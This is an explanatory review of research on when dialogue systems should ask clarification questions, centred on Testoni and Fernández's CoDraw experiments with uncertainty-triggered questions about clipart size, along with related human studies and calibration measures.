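# Testoni and Fernández on using uncertainty to decide when a dialogue system should ask for clarification

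## Clarification requests and Fernández's earlier research on them

Dialogue systems are programs that converse with people, often to complete a task. Testoni and Fernández (2024), in *Asking the Right Question at the Right Time*, studied whether such a system is uncertain when people in the same position ask for clarification. They found only a weak relation. They then built an agent that asked for clarification when its own uncertainty was high, and it did better than versions that decided when to ask based on when people did.

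Raquel Fernández is professor of computational linguistics and dialogue systems at the University of Amsterdam and has published on clarification since 2007. Alberto Testoni completed a doctorate at the University of Trento, joined Fernández in Amsterdam as a postdoctoral researcher, and now works at the Amsterdam UMC hospital, studying how far language models' confidence can be trusted in healthcare.

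A clarification request is an utterance that asks a partner to resolve a problem in hearing, understanding or accepting what the partner said. A clarification question is a clarification request phrased as a question, the form that the systems discussed here produce. Suppose one person describes a picture over the telephone and another draws it. The describer says, "Put the bus next to the tree." The drawer has two buses to choose from and asks, "Which bus, the yellow one?" The describer says yes. The drawer then asks, "And how big?" and the describer answers, "Quite big."

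The question about the yellow bus deals with referential ambiguity, because "the bus" could refer to either of two things. The question about size deals with underspecification, where what the instruction says is clear, but it leaves out something the listener needs. Both questions serve grounding, the process by which partners in a conversation establish that they have understood each other.

Baan, Daheim and colleagues (2023) give examples of other forms of ambiguity in *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation*, a survey that Fernández co-wrote. In "I have a date", the date may be a fruit or an appointment, and in "the fish is ready to eat", the fish may be about to eat or about to be eaten. They count underspecification as a kind of ambiguity, so the two are not sharply distinct. Testoni and Fernández name ambiguity and underspecification as the usual triggers of clarification requests,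 when they leave the listener too unsure to go on.

### Entropy and calibration

A neural network that has to pick the size of a tree does not go straight to "large". It first spreads probability over the options, and entropy measures how evenly it does so. For options with probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

where an option with probability zero adds nothing. If the model puts everything on "large", H is 0. If it puts 80% on "large" and 10% each on "medium" and "small", H is about 0.92. Equal thirds give about 1.58, the most that three options allow.

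Entropy measures only how spread out a model's probabilities are. A model that puts 99% on "large" has low entropy even if it is wrong half the time. Calibration measures how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about seven in ten of the days with a 70% forecast. Two measures of this are the expected calibration error, which is common, and the Brier score, and lower is better on both. The expected calibration error sorts predictions into groups by their stated probability and averages the gap between that probability and the share of correct predictions in each group. The Brier score averages the squared difference between the stated probabilities and the actual outcomes.

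Baan and colleagues point out that it is not obvious why a model's probabilities should be informative about its errors, since they are computed with the model's design and learned parameters treated as fixed, and so leave out any doubt about those. An agent that asks for clarification when its entropy is high relies on the probabilities being informative in this way. If the model is badly calibrated, the agent will ask about things it would have got right and fail to ask when it is about to make a mistake.

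### When people let a problem pass

Most research on clarification requests starts from recordings of conversations. Researchers find a request and work back to the problem that prompted it, so problems that nobody mentioned are very hard to study. In 2007, Schlangen and Fernández avoided this difficulty in *Speaking through a noisy channel* by causing the problems themselves.

They put two people in separate soundproof rooms, connected by headsets. One read items from a screen and dictated them, and the other typed them. In the experimental group, a program replaced about 10% of the dictating speaker's signal with noise, at random points. The typist's speech was unaffected. There were 44 items of four kinds: strings of numbers, ordinary sentences, idioms, and idioms with one word changed, such as "All doors lead to Rome". The kinds differ in how much the context helps a listener recover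 what is missing. The other digits in a string give no clue to a missing one. The rest of a familiar idiom makes a missing word easy to guess, but in an altered idiom it suggests the wrong word.

Sixteen pairs took part. Two runs were lost to equipment failure and two to unsuitable participants, leaving 12 usable recordings, 205 minutes in all, with and without noise. The noise certainly caused clarification requests. About 1% of the items without noise drew any, compared with 55% of the items with noise. But a noisy item could contain several bursts of noise, and 71% of the individual bursts drew no request.

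Clarification requests were more likely when noise hid more of an utterance. The rate was 18% when the noise hid part of a word, 55% when it hid a whole word and 63% when it hid a whole phrase. By share of the utterance lost, the rate rose from 14% for less than a tenth to 70% for two thirds, with a dip from 47% at a third to 43% at a half. Noise over dictated material led to a request 30% of the time, compared with 1.2% for noise over the talk around it.

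The form of the requests depended on how much speech was missing. When little was missing, typists mostly repeated, with a rising tone, what they had heard, so the speaker could confirm it. When more was missing, they tended to repeat the words up to the gap and trail off on a drawn-out vowel, leaving the speaker to fill it. One typist used several methods on a single sentence. Having lost the words "right word", the typist trailed off just before them. The speaker repeated the phrase, but noise covered "word" again, and the typist asked, "Word or verbs?"

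Schlangen and Fernández concluded that asking for clarification depends on a judgement of how much the missing material matters. They turned this into a policy for dialogue systems. The system first decides whether the material is important. If it is, the system offers a guess where possible and shows where the problem lies. If the problem was in hearing, it repeats what it heard with rising intonation.

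The strings of numbers fit this account less well than the rest. A lost digit matters and can't be recovered from context, yet noise in numbers went without a request most often, 78% of the time against 56% for ordinary idioms. Schlangen and Fernández suggest that speakers expect trouble with numbers and altered idioms and put in more effort from the start. They measure effort as the average number of times the speaker said each word of an item. Without noise, this was high for altered idioms, at 1.54, but for numbers it was 1.23, about the same as for ordinary idioms (1.21). Something else probably explains the result for numbers, but it is hard to say what from 12 recordings, only some of them noisy.

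A companion paper, *Beyond Repair* (Schlangen and Fernández, 2007), suggests that people do worse when they don't ask for clarification. It used the same kind of noise in a different task, in which one person told another where to place the pieces of a puzzle. In the nine usable recordings, only 28 of the 561 utterances with noise in them (5%) led to a clarification request. Pairs with noise took 1,130 seconds on average, compared with 618 for pairs without it, and 57% of their placements succeeded, compared with 89%. They spent the extra time repairing wrong placements, and very little of it asking what the other person had said.

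Timing seems to explain part of this. Listeners asked for clarification about 8% of the time when the noise was in the last utterance before their turn, and less than 1% of the time when it was one utterance earlier. No request in the recordings concerned anything further back. Schlangen and Fernández speculate that listeners thought the missing information wasn't worth an interruption and preferred to try a piece and see. That judgement was often wrong in this task. This makes it difficult to train a system on the moments when people ask, because people also stay silent at many moments when they have missed something they needed.

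### From hearing to acceptance

Conversations can go wrong because noise makes speech hard to hear, but they can also go wrong when the listener hears every word. The psychologist Herbert Clark, in *Using Language* (1996), divided grounding into four levels. At the first, contact, the partners attend to each other, and a failure may prompt "Are you talking to me?" At the second, perception, the listener makes out the signal ("What did you say?"). At the third, understanding, the listener grasps its meaning ("What did you mean?"). At the fourth, uptake, the listener recognises what the speaker wants and accepts it.

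Most earlier work on clarification had dealt with perception and understanding. In *Clarification Requests at the Level of Uptake* (2014), Schlöder and Fernández looked at requests made after the listener has understood an utterance but before accepting it. They follow Clark in treating every utterance as proposing a joint project. An assertion proposes that both parties believe something, and a question proposes that the listener answer it. These proposals have preconditions: the speaker needs a reason for the project, the listener must have no reason against it, and both need the knowledge and ability it requires. In a clarification request at this level, the listener asks about one of these preconditions.

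In one of Schlöder and Fernández's examples, from the British National Corpus, a speaker says that Vic has cream in his food and the listener asks, "How do you know?" The listener has heard and understood the claim but questions whether the speaker has the knowledge to make it. The speaker settles the matter by answering that it said so on the menu. In another example, a speaker suggests that the listener pop in to fetch fishing magazines. The listener asks, "Why?" and the speaker replies, "Well why not?" Schlöder and Fernández think the reply makes sense because listeners are supposed to cooperate unless they have a reason not to. A bare "Why?" therefore hints at an objection, and the speaker asks to hear it.

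In all these cases, the listener knows what the speaker intends. That is not always true at uptake, the last of Clark's levels. Schlöder and Fernández (2015) argued in *Clarifying Intentions in Dialogue* that this level treats two different things as one: recognising an intention and adopting it. Recognition is the problem when someone in a meeting says "I think that's all" and a colleague asks "Meeting's over?" The colleague has understood the sentence but is unsure whether it was meant to close the meeting. When someone says "I'd say two" and a colleague asks "Why?", the problem is adoption, because the colleague understands the proposal but is not yet ready to accept it.

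To see whether annotators could tell the two apart, they used the AMI Meeting Corpus, in which groups of four play a team designing a television remote control. They searched it for questions that opened a speaker's turn, responded directly to something another person had said, and were answered by that person. They found 338 candidates, which two expert annotators sorted while able to see the surrounding conversation.

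| Category | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not a clarification request | 90 | 27% |
| Problem of hearing or understanding | 78 | 23% |
| Recognising an intention | 53 | 16% |
| Adopting an intention | 77 | 23% |
| Ambiguous | 40 | 12% |

Both annotators labelled the same third of the questions, and their agreement on it was 0.76 by Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance and reaches 1 when two people agree every time. That is good agreement for so subtle a task, but the score covers all five categories together. Schlöder and Fernández give no separate figure for distinguishing recognition from adoption, which is what they set out to test. In a pilot study, some annotators had also struggled to tell requests about adoption from questions that were not clarification requests.

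The shares should also be read with some care because the search left out short requests such as "huh?", which have a different label in the corpus. Once Schlöder and Fernández added those and dropped the questions that were not clarification requests, problems of hearing and understanding made up 62% of 443 requests, and the two kinds of intention problem made up 29%. They estimated that the search found about half of the requests in the corpus. In a hand count of 2,500 turns, about 2% prompted a clarification request, compared with the 4% and 5.8% that other researchers had reported for other collections.

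Their definition of adoption includes requests for information that the listener needs to carry out a proposal. By that definition, when someone drawing from instructions asks "how big?", the question seems to belong at the level of uptake, because the drawer knows what the speaker wants but cannot yet do it properly. The 2024 agent asks this kind of question.

### Agents that ask

By 2018 Fernández was also working on programs that ask questions, using GuessWhat?!, a game in which one player finds an object in a photograph by asking another player yes-or-no questions. Earlier agents asked a fixed number of questions and then guessed. In *Ask No More*, Shekhar, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2018) built two versions of an agent with an added module that decides after each answer whether to ask again or guess. With a limit of ten questions, 75% and 84% of their games contained a repeated question,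 compared with 98% for an agent that always asked ten, and accuracy stayed about the same. One version could learn either from the points at which human players had stopped asking or from the points at which the agent's own guess would have been right, and it did better with the latter. The results were different in a follow-up that Fernández and Testoni both worked on, *Jointly Learning to See, Ask, Decide when to Stop, and then GuessWhat* (Shekhar, Testoni and colleagues, 2019). With up to eight questions allowed, a module trained on human stopping points lowered its agent's accuracy by less than one point. A module trained on the agent's own success lowered the accuracy of a different, stronger agent by about 4.5 points, which the researchers attributed to errors in the dialogues that the agent had generated for its training.

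Which question to ask is a separate problem from when to ask. In *Looking for Confirmations*, Testoni and Bernardi (2021) had an agent choose questions in the same game by trying to confirm a working guess. The agent took its most likely candidate as the guess, predicted the answer to each of three possible questions assuming the guess was right, and asked the question that would most raise its confidence in the guess. It found the object in 51.4% of games, compared with 47.0% when it asked the question that its language component rated most probable. Human guessers who read the dialogues also did better with the confirming questions (77% compared with 70.8%).

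Neither line of work measured the agent's uncertainty itself. In 2018, Shekhar and colleagues considered using entropy over the candidate objects but left it out because human players do not see the list of candidates until they decide to guess. Five years later, Baan and colleagues made the general case for using uncertainty and named clarification questions among its applications. They also want systems to distinguish between sources of uncertainty, which a single entropy figure does not do, so that a system can ask for clarification when the input is ambiguous and decline to answer when the input is unlike anything in its training.

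## Does the model's uncertainty predict when people ask?

Testoni and Fernández needed a task that both people and a model had done, with a record of when the people asked for clarification, so that they could compare the model's uncertainty with those questions. They used CoDraw, a two-player drawing game from Kim, Chen and colleagues (2017).

### CoDraw and the Silent Drawer

One player, the Teller, sees a clipart scene of children in a park and describes it in text. The other, the Drawer, starts with an empty canvas and rebuilds the scene without seeing the original. The Drawer picks from a library of 58 cliparts, places them anywhere on the canvas, sets each to one of three sizes and turns it to face left or right. Most scenes contain six cliparts. The players take turns sending messages of up to 140 characters, and the Teller may look at the Drawer's canvas once. Kim and colleagues collected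 9,993 of these dialogues, typically about seven rounds long, and saved the canvas after every round.

A similarity score from 0 to 5 measures success. It rewards each clipart that appears in both scenes according to how well its size, position and other attributes match, and penalises missing or extra cliparts. Testoni and Fernández revised the score to weight its components equally and to ignore the orientation of symmetrical cliparts, among other changes. Human pairs average 4.17 on the original score and 4.42 on the revised one, which Testoni and Fernández use for their own results.

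Kim and colleagues also built a neural network, called the Silent Drawer, that plays the Drawer but sends no messages. Because about 62% of human Drawers' messages were a single word or symbol, such as "ok", the researchers reasoned that a Drawer could do the task without talking. They left clarification questions for future work. But one of their results suggests that conversation helps. People who drew from recorded Teller messages scored 3.83, compared with 4.17 for people with a live Teller, and the researchers thought this might be partly because a recording can't answer questions.

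The Silent Drawer takes the Teller's latest message and the current state of the canvas as input. A recurrent network converts the message into a list of numbers, and a second network combines this list with the canvas to score each of the 58 cliparts. The Silent Drawer adds every clipart that scores above zero, with the size, orientation and position it predicts. It learned from the moves of human Drawers and averages 3.31 on the revised score.

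*Instruction Clarification Requests in Multimodal Collaborative Dialogue Games* (Madureira and Schlangen, 2023) identified the clarification requests in the dialogues. Two annotators read the 13,727 different messages that Drawers had sent and marked a message as a request if the Drawer seemed to want more information to carry out an instruction. Their agreement was very high (Cohen's kappa of 0.92). They found 8,807 requests, about 11% of all Drawer messages. About 59% of the dialogues had no requests, and the others had 2.2 on average.

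Testoni and Fernández used a second version of this annotation, which Madureira and Schlangen describe in *Are you telling me to put glasses on the dog?* It contains 8,765 requests and also labels what each one was about. Requests were most often about the relation between objects, followed by their position in the scene. Size ranked fifth of six attributes.

### Four measures of uncertainty

Testoni and Fernández measured the Silent Drawer's uncertainty about four decisions. For the choice of clipart, they used the clipart's score. The model adds a clipart to the canvas only if it scores above zero, so a score just above zero means high uncertainty. For size and orientation, they used the entropy of the network's probabilities over the options.

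Testoni and Fernández used a different method to measure uncertainty about position, because the network outputs two coordinates and no probabilities. They trained five copies of the Drawer from different random starting points and measured the variance of the positions the copies predicted. If all five put the tree in the same place, uncertainty is low.

These measures cover only the cliparts that the Drawer draws. If a clipart scores just below zero, the Drawer has come close to drawing it, but the measures leave out this uncertainty.

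### The test

The test used the 1,002 dialogues that CoDraw sets aside for testing. Testoni and Fernández gave the Silent Drawer each Teller instruction in turn and recorded its four uncertainty values. If it drew several cliparts at once, they took the highest uncertainty for each measure. (Taking the average made no significant difference.) They then fitted a logistic regression to 70% of the dialogues, to predict whether the human Drawer had asked for clarification in reply to that instruction. The regression has the form

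P(request) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁u₁ + b₂u₂ + b₃u₃ + b₄u₄))

where u₁ to u₄ are the four measures and fitting chooses the values of b. They tested it on the remaining 30%.

Testoni and Fernández scored the predictions by average precision, which suits rare events. This metric uses a ranking of all turns from the most to the least likely to contain a clarification request. For each turn that contains a real request, precision is the share of real requests among the turns down to that point. Average precision is the mean of these shares. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of all turns that contain a request.

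The regression scored 0.188, compared with 0.142 for random guessing, a small but statistically significant difference. Only uncertainty about which clipart to draw was a significant predictor. Its coefficient was about −0.39. If the raw score went into the regression, this means people asked more often when the Drawer's scores were low. The coefficients for size were close to zero, between 0.002 and 0.006. The exact values deserve some caution because, at each stage of training, the coefficients for clipart, size and orientation are oddly identical to three decimals across five separately trained Drawers.

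Testoni and Fernández report a less favourable result in the appendix, where they calculated the regression's F1 score. This score combines the share of predicted requests that were real with the share of real requests that the regression predicted. It was lower than for random guessing in 18 of 20 runs, and after full training it averaged 0.47, compared with 0.51 for random guessing. Unlike average precision, F1 requires a yes-or-no prediction for each turn. The regression may have predicted "no" almost every time because requests are rare. If the reported score is the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", always predicting "no" would score about 0.47.

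More training barely improved average precision, which went from 0.184 after the first pass through the training data to 0.188 after the fifteenth. Over the same period, the Drawer's similarity score rose from 3.03 to 3.34 and its uncertainty fell. Testoni and Fernández take this as a sign that the Drawer is reasonably well calibrated, but the evidence is weak because an overconfident model would also become more certain as it learned. Replacing the part of the network that processes messages with larger language models of the time, BERT and RoBERTa, gave an average precision of about 0.18. Those versions also drew worse, so they don't show what a more capable Drawer would do.

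They also tried separating two sources of uncertainty. Data uncertainty comes from the input, for example when an instruction leaves something open. Model uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned. With N copies of the Drawer, where pₙ is the probability distribution from copy n and H is entropy,

total uncertainty = H(average of the pₙ)

data uncertainty = average of the H(pₙ)

model uncertainty = total uncertainty − data uncertainty

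Suppose two copies of the model have to decide whether a bear faces left or right. If both give 50% to each, the total uncertainty is 1 and all of it is data uncertainty. If one is certain of left and the other of right, the total is still 1, but all of it is model uncertainty because it comes from the copies' disagreement. Adding these measures of uncertainty to the regression left average precision at 0.19.

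The regression may also miss a real relation between uncertainty and clarification requests, because it predicts requests about anything. Uncertainty about size should mainly predict requests about size, which are a small part of the total. Testoni and Fernández did not test each uncertainty measure against requests about the same attribute.

### How consistent are people?

Testoni and Fernández think the relation is weak partly because people differ in when they ask. To check, they used keywords to group the Tellers' opening instructions by what they left out, and counted how often Drawers replied with a clarification request. They used only opening instructions so that earlier conversation couldn't affect the reply.

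| Opening instruction | Number | Drew a request | Share of requests about the missing attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clipart, size and location given | 3,805 | 7.6% | n/a |
| One clipart, no size | 1,388 | 19.5% | 40.0% |
| One clipart, no location | 76 | 46.1% | 57.1% |
| One or more cliparts, no size | 2,274 | 23.1% | 27.1% |
| One or more cliparts, no location | 240 | 48.8% | 48.3% |

About 6% of the 2,274 instructions that left out size led to a request about size, and about 24% of the 240 that left out location led to a request about location. Drawers therefore usually did not ask for missing information, much as listeners in the 2007 noise experiment did not ask about most bursts of noise. But for a single clipart, requests were about two and a half times as common when the size was missing as when the instruction was complete, and six times as common when the location was missing.

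These figures come from different players reacting to different instructions. A stronger test is to give several people the same instruction, which Madureira and Schlangen (2024) did in a pilot study, *It Couldn't Help But Overhear*. Three annotators saw the recent messages, the half-finished drawing and the available cliparts at 90 moments from CoDraw games. They chose what to do next and could type a clarification request. The original player had made a request in half of the cases.

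The annotators barely agreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.10 among the three and 0.02 with the original player included. One annotator made a request in 36% of cases and another in 85%. The annotators' average F1 score against the original players' decisions was 0.51. Madureira and Schlangen note that this is not much above the best trained models' 0.41, but the two figures are hard to compare. Half the moments in the annotators' sample led to a request, so random guessing would also score about 0.5, whereas only about 11% did in the models' data.

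This supports the idea that people are inconsistent, although the study is small and the annotators were reading someone else's conversation. Madureira and Schlangen stress the difference between reading a conversation and taking part in it, since participants understand it better. They distinguish between everything that someone could ask about an utterance and what a particular listener needs to ask. An outside reader can judge what could be asked much better than what the listener needs to ask.

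But inconsistency can't be the whole explanation, because models trained directly on human requests predict them much better than the Drawer's uncertainty does. The first such model, by Madureira and Schlangen, had an average precision of 0.347 on the test dialogues, compared with 0.113 for random guessing. It seems to have done well partly by recognising players who ask a lot. When Madureira and Schlangen removed the Drawer's earlier messages from its input, average precision on a separate set of dialogues fell from about 0.40 to 0.31, while removing the Teller's earlier messages made almost no difference. Even 0.31 is well above the 0.188 for the Drawer's uncertainty. This comparison is rough because the sets of turns aren't identical, but it suggests that human requests contain a pattern that the four uncertainty measures don't capture.

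In *Taking Action Towards Graceful Interaction*, Madureira and Schlangen (2024) tried to improve on this with a transformer, a more powerful kind of network, that also received the list of cliparts available to the player. Average precision rose only to 0.38, and to 0.42 in the best version, which was also trained to detect the player's drawing actions. Predicting which cliparts a request was about was much easier, at about 0.75, when the model was told that a request had been made. So what people ask about seems more regular than when they ask.

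Madureira and Schlangen also trained a model only to choose drawing actions, and measured its certainty as the gap between its probability of acting on a clipart and its probability of leaving it alone. At turns where people had made a request, its lowest certainty for any clipart averaged 0.36, compared with 0.53 at other turns. The averages differed clearly and in the expected direction, but the two groups overlapped a lot. When they used certainty to predict requests, average precision was only 0.080, which is worse than random guessing. One possible reason for this strange result is that they ranked the turns with high certainty first. Reversing the order would probably beat chance, but with so much overlap it would be unlikely to predict requests well.

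### Unsure but silent

People may also have good reasons to stay silent when they are unsure. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Act or Clarify?* that people ask when acting without full information risks a substantial loss. They call this loss expected regret, which is how much worse someone's best available action is, on average, than the action they would choose if they knew everything. Suppose a Drawer thinks that a tree is equally likely to be small, medium or large. The entropy is 1.58 regardless of the penalty for drawing the wrong size. With a penalty of 0.1 points, guessing loses about 0.07 points on average, which hardly justifies a question. With a penalty of one point, guessing loses about 0.67.

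In one of their experiments, 125 people chose replies for, say, a bartender whose customer asks what drinks there are. Not knowing what kind of drink the customer wanted made people ask more often when there were eight drinks to list, but not when there were four. In another, 120 people rated how likely they would be to ask when a friend told them, for example, to get a pot from a kitchen cabinet. Having two cabinets instead of one raised the rating by an estimated 20 points out of 100, and a third cabinet added nothing. More serious mistakes, such as breaking down the wrong door, raised it by another 4 or 5 points. The situations were imagined, but the results suggest that whether people ask depends on the effort of listing the options and the seriousness of a mistake as well as on uncertainty, and that asking may not become steadily more common as uncertainty rises.

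Mistakes are easy to fix in CoDraw because the Drawer can move or resize clipart at any time. Madureira and Schlangen note that the Teller's one look at the canvas may also encourage both players to settle for an approximate drawing first. Something similar happens in Minecraft building games, in which an architect tells a builder what to make. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) examined 100 such dialogues and found only one ambiguous reference close to the subject of a later clarification question. Builders usually acted first and then checked with a question such as "like this?" However, the sample had only 40 ambiguous references, and many were harmless, such as "that's perfect".

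### Uncertainty can still detect ambiguity

A model's uncertainty may reflect unclear instructions even if it doesn't match people's questions. In *Aligning Predictive Uncertainty with Clarification Questions in Grounded Dialog*, Naszádi, Manggala and Monz (2023) first studied this with a simple game in which a network sees two objects and a word, and picks the object that the word describes. If both objects are yellow and the word is "yellow", the network should give each a probability of 50%. A single network tended to be too confident in one of them. Averaging ten networks brought the probabilities much closer to 50%, and this better calibration made ambiguous words easier to tell apart from clear ones.

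They then trained a builder for the Minecraft task and tested whether its uncertainty separated the turns where people had asked for clarification from the turns where they had built something. They measured this as the chance that the builder is more uncertain at a random clarification turn than at a random building turn, so 0.5 means no separation. Across different measures of uncertainty and two sets of dialogues, the results ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 and were generally better for the averaged networks. The relation is about as weak as it was in CoDraw.

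The results were very different when Naszádi and colleagues made clear instructions ambiguous by removing a colour, removing a number, or changing the colour of a block that the instruction referred to. Uncertainty rose in up to 95% of cases when a colour was missing, 88% when a number was missing and 83% when the reference was wrong. These are the best results from many measures, but a standard entropy measure still rose in 92%, 79% and 66% of cases. The builder's uncertainty therefore responded to ambiguity in the instruction. But it also rose as the conversation and the structure grew, even when the builder performed just as well, so no single threshold worked across whole dialogues. This may matter less for the Silent Drawer, which reads only the latest message.

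The model Drawer's uncertainty may therefore still be useful, despite its weak relation to clarification requests in CoDraw. That weak relation doesn't establish how closely the model's uncertainty matches people's, because a clarification request is an imperfect sign of human uncertainty. Testoni and Fernández note that CoDraw doesn't record reaction times or eye movements, which might have revealed hesitation. It also doesn't identify players, so nobody can tell whether a dialogue without requests was clear throughout or had a human Drawer who preferred to guess.

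The Silent Drawer is also a small network, with about 3.3 million parameters, and has far less knowledge than a person. Human Drawers pick from a set of 28 cliparts that varies from game to game, while the Silent Drawer always picks from all 58. If a player's set includes only one of the three trees, "the tree" is clear to the player, but the network still has three trees to choose from.

### Human requests as training data

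Testoni and Fernández conclude that imitating people may not be the best way to teach a system when to ask. Madureira and Schlangen came to share this doubt after their improved models made little progress. A model trained on CoDraw learns from players with different habits, and nobody knows what another player would have done at the same point. They recommend more work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions, and they want researchers to judge systems by whether their questions help in the game.

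A model can learn a general tendency from inconsistent examples, and Drawers do ask more often when an instruction leaves something out, so disagreement among people is not a decisive objection by itself. The mismatch between the players and the model seems to be a bigger problem. People's requests depend on what they know, which cliparts they have and how much they mind a mistake, and all of these can differ for the model. Even if every player asked at the same moments, the Silent Drawer might need help at different ones.

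## An agent that asks when its own uncertainty is high

Testoni and Fernández next built QDrawer, a Drawer that decides when to ask based on its own uncertainty, regardless of when people asked. It asks only about size, because every clipart has one, Tellers often leave it out, and a program can answer the question in one word. Position would have been harder, because phrases such as "a bit to the left" don't correspond to exact coordinates.

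### One turn of the game

The instructions come from recorded CoDraw games, as they did for the Silent Drawer. QDrawer reads the latest exchange between Drawer and Teller, picks the cliparts to draw, and gives each one a probability of being small, medium or large. If the entropy of a clipart's three probabilities is above a set threshold, QDrawer asks about its size, for example, "what size is the tree?" It can ask about up to two cliparts at once, choosing those with the highest entropy. A program looks up the true size in the target scene and answers in the Teller's place: "The tree is large." QDrawer then draws based on the question, the answer and the current canvas.

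Testoni and Fernández tried thresholds of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.1. The table shows what QDrawer would do with some made-up probabilities.

| Small, medium, large | Entropy | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 1.30 | asks | asks | asks |
| 0.75, 0.20, 0.05 | 0.99 | asks | asks | draws |
| 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.22 | draws | draws | draws |
| 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 1.18 | asks | asks | asks |
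| 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 1.00 | asks | asks | draws |

At a threshold of 0.3, QDrawer asks unless it gives one size a probability of about 95% or more.

These entropies are in bits, which means they use base-2 logarithms. Testoni and Fernández don't name their unit, but it must also be bits. They computed entropy with SciPy, a software library that uses natural logarithms by default. With natural logarithms, the entropy of three options can't exceed 1.099, so QDrawer would never ask a question at a threshold of 1.1. But it asked at least one question in 57% of dialogues at that threshold.

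The last two rows of the table show a weakness of using entropy to decide when to ask. With probabilities of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, the best guess is wrong 30% of the time, and QDrawer asks at every threshold. When the probability is split evenly between small and medium, the best guess is wrong half the time, but QDrawer draws without asking at a threshold of 1.1.

### Learning to revise a drawing

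An answer about a clipart is useless if the agent can't change that clipart once it is on the canvas. The Silent Drawer had this problem because of its loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. The part of the loss for choosing which cliparts to add at each turn was a cross-entropy loss, which adds −log p for each decision, where p is the probability the network gave to what the human Drawer did.

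This part of the loss counted only cliparts that the person had just added. If the person enlarged a tree from an earlier turn, the loss left the tree out, so the network wasn't trained to give it a high score. Because the Drawer acts only on cliparts that score above zero, it would tend to ignore "The tree is large" if the tree was already there. Testoni and Fernández changed the loss to count modified cliparts as well as new ones. QDrawer could then learn to give a high score to any clipart that the latest messages were about.

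### Results

Testoni and Fernández compared QDrawer with the Silent Drawer and with two versions that based the timing of their questions on human behavior. One asked about size at the turns where the human Drawer had. The other asked at turns selected by the Decider, a separate network that Madureira and Schlangen trained in 2023 to predict human clarification requests. The Decider chose only when to ask, and the agent still used its size entropy to choose which cliparts to ask about.

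To isolate the effect of the questions, Testoni and Fernández took the dialogues with at least one question, removed the questions, and measured how much worse the agent did. The last two columns of the table show the results.

| When the agent asks | Size accuracy | Similarity score | Size accuracy gained from questions | Similarity gained from questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (Silent Drawer) | 76.9% | 3.31 | n/a | n/a |
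| When people asked about size | 77.3% | 3.31 | 6.2 points | 0.04 (not significant) |
| When the Decider says to | 80.1% | 3.34 | 7.1 points | 0.06 |
| Entropy above 1.1 | 82.4% | 3.36 | 9.8 points | 0.09 |
| Entropy above 0.7 | 86.0% | 3.39 | 11.0 points | 0.09 |
| Entropy above 0.3 | 87.3% | 3.40 | 11.0 points | 0.09 |

The changes to QDrawer's training don't seem to explain any of its lead over the Silent Drawer. If we subtract the gains from questions, weighted by the share of dialogues that included a question, QDrawer's size accuracy is about 76.7%, almost the same as the Silent Drawer's.

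The improvement in size accuracy is large, but it depends on answers that are always correct and always worded the same way. A person might answer "pretty big" or misread the question. Even with perfect answers, QDrawer got about 13% of sizes wrong at the lowest threshold, where it asked about 3.5 questions per dialogue. With up to two cliparts per question, those questions could have covered all six cliparts in a typical scene. Either many of them covered only one clipart or repeated an earlier one, or QDrawer didn't always use the answers.

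The overall drawing improved much less. Its similarity score rose from 3.31 to 3.40, which closes about 8% of the gap to human pairs, who score 4.42. Size is only one part of that score, and if the score kept rising at the same rate as more sizes were corrected, getting every size right would add only about 0.2 points. When Testoni and Fernández let QDrawer ask about orientation too, the score rose to 3.46. This suggests that the method extends to other attributes, although they describe the test as exploratory. The method remains untested on position and the relations between objects, which people ask about most.

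Calibration also improved. The expected calibration error for size fell from 0.10 for the Silent Drawer to 0.05 for QDrawer at the 0.3 threshold, and the Brier score fell from 0.36 to 0.28. Testoni and Fernández conclude that asking questions improves the model's calibration. But an agent that has just received the right answer can be both confident and correct, which improves both measures. QDrawer needs its probabilities to be informative before it asks, and these figures don't show that those earlier probabilities improved. The Silent Drawer's error of 0.10 is probably a better guide to how informative they are. That model's confidence differed from its accuracy by about ten percentage points on average, which seems good enough for a threshold to work.

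### More questions or better timing?

QDrawer's advantage may not come only from asking more questions. At the highest threshold, 1.1, it reached a higher size accuracy than the Decider version (82.4% compared with 80.1%), probably with fewer questions. Testoni and Fernández report the share of dialogues with at least one question and the average number of questions in those dialogues. Multiplying the two gives QDrawer's average over all dialogues, which is about 3.5 questions at a threshold of 0.3, 2.3 at 0.7 and 1.05 at 1.1. The Decider version averages at most 1.5.

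Testoni and Fernández also tested a version that asked at random turns, and compared all three methods at different numbers of questions. QDrawer was clearly more accurate than the others, even when it asked few questions. The Decider version did almost exactly as well as random timing. This comparison is the best evidence in the paper that the agent's own uncertainty is a useful signal, because it separates the effect of when the agent asks from the effect of how often it asks.

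The gain in size accuracy per question shrinks as the agent asks more. At an entropy threshold of 1.1, the agent asks about one question per dialogue, and its size accuracy is 5.5 points higher than the Silent Drawer's. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 adds about 1.2 questions and 3.6 points. Lowering it again to 0.3 adds another 1.2 questions but only 1.3 points. This should happen if entropy picks out the cliparts that most need a question.

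The evidence against human timing is weaker. Madureira and Schlangen found that about a fifth of human requests concerned size, or roughly 0.2 size questions per dialogue. An agent that asks so rarely can't gain much overall, however good its timing. The gain within dialogues that had a question is a fairer measure, and human timing still did worse on it, gaining 6.2 points compared with 9.8 for QDrawer at its highest threshold. However, QDrawer averaged 1.84 questions in those dialogues, and Testoni and Fernández don't give the equivalent number for the human-timing version. They did test whether the template wording explained the smaller gain by restoring the questions people had typed, but the gains became even smaller.

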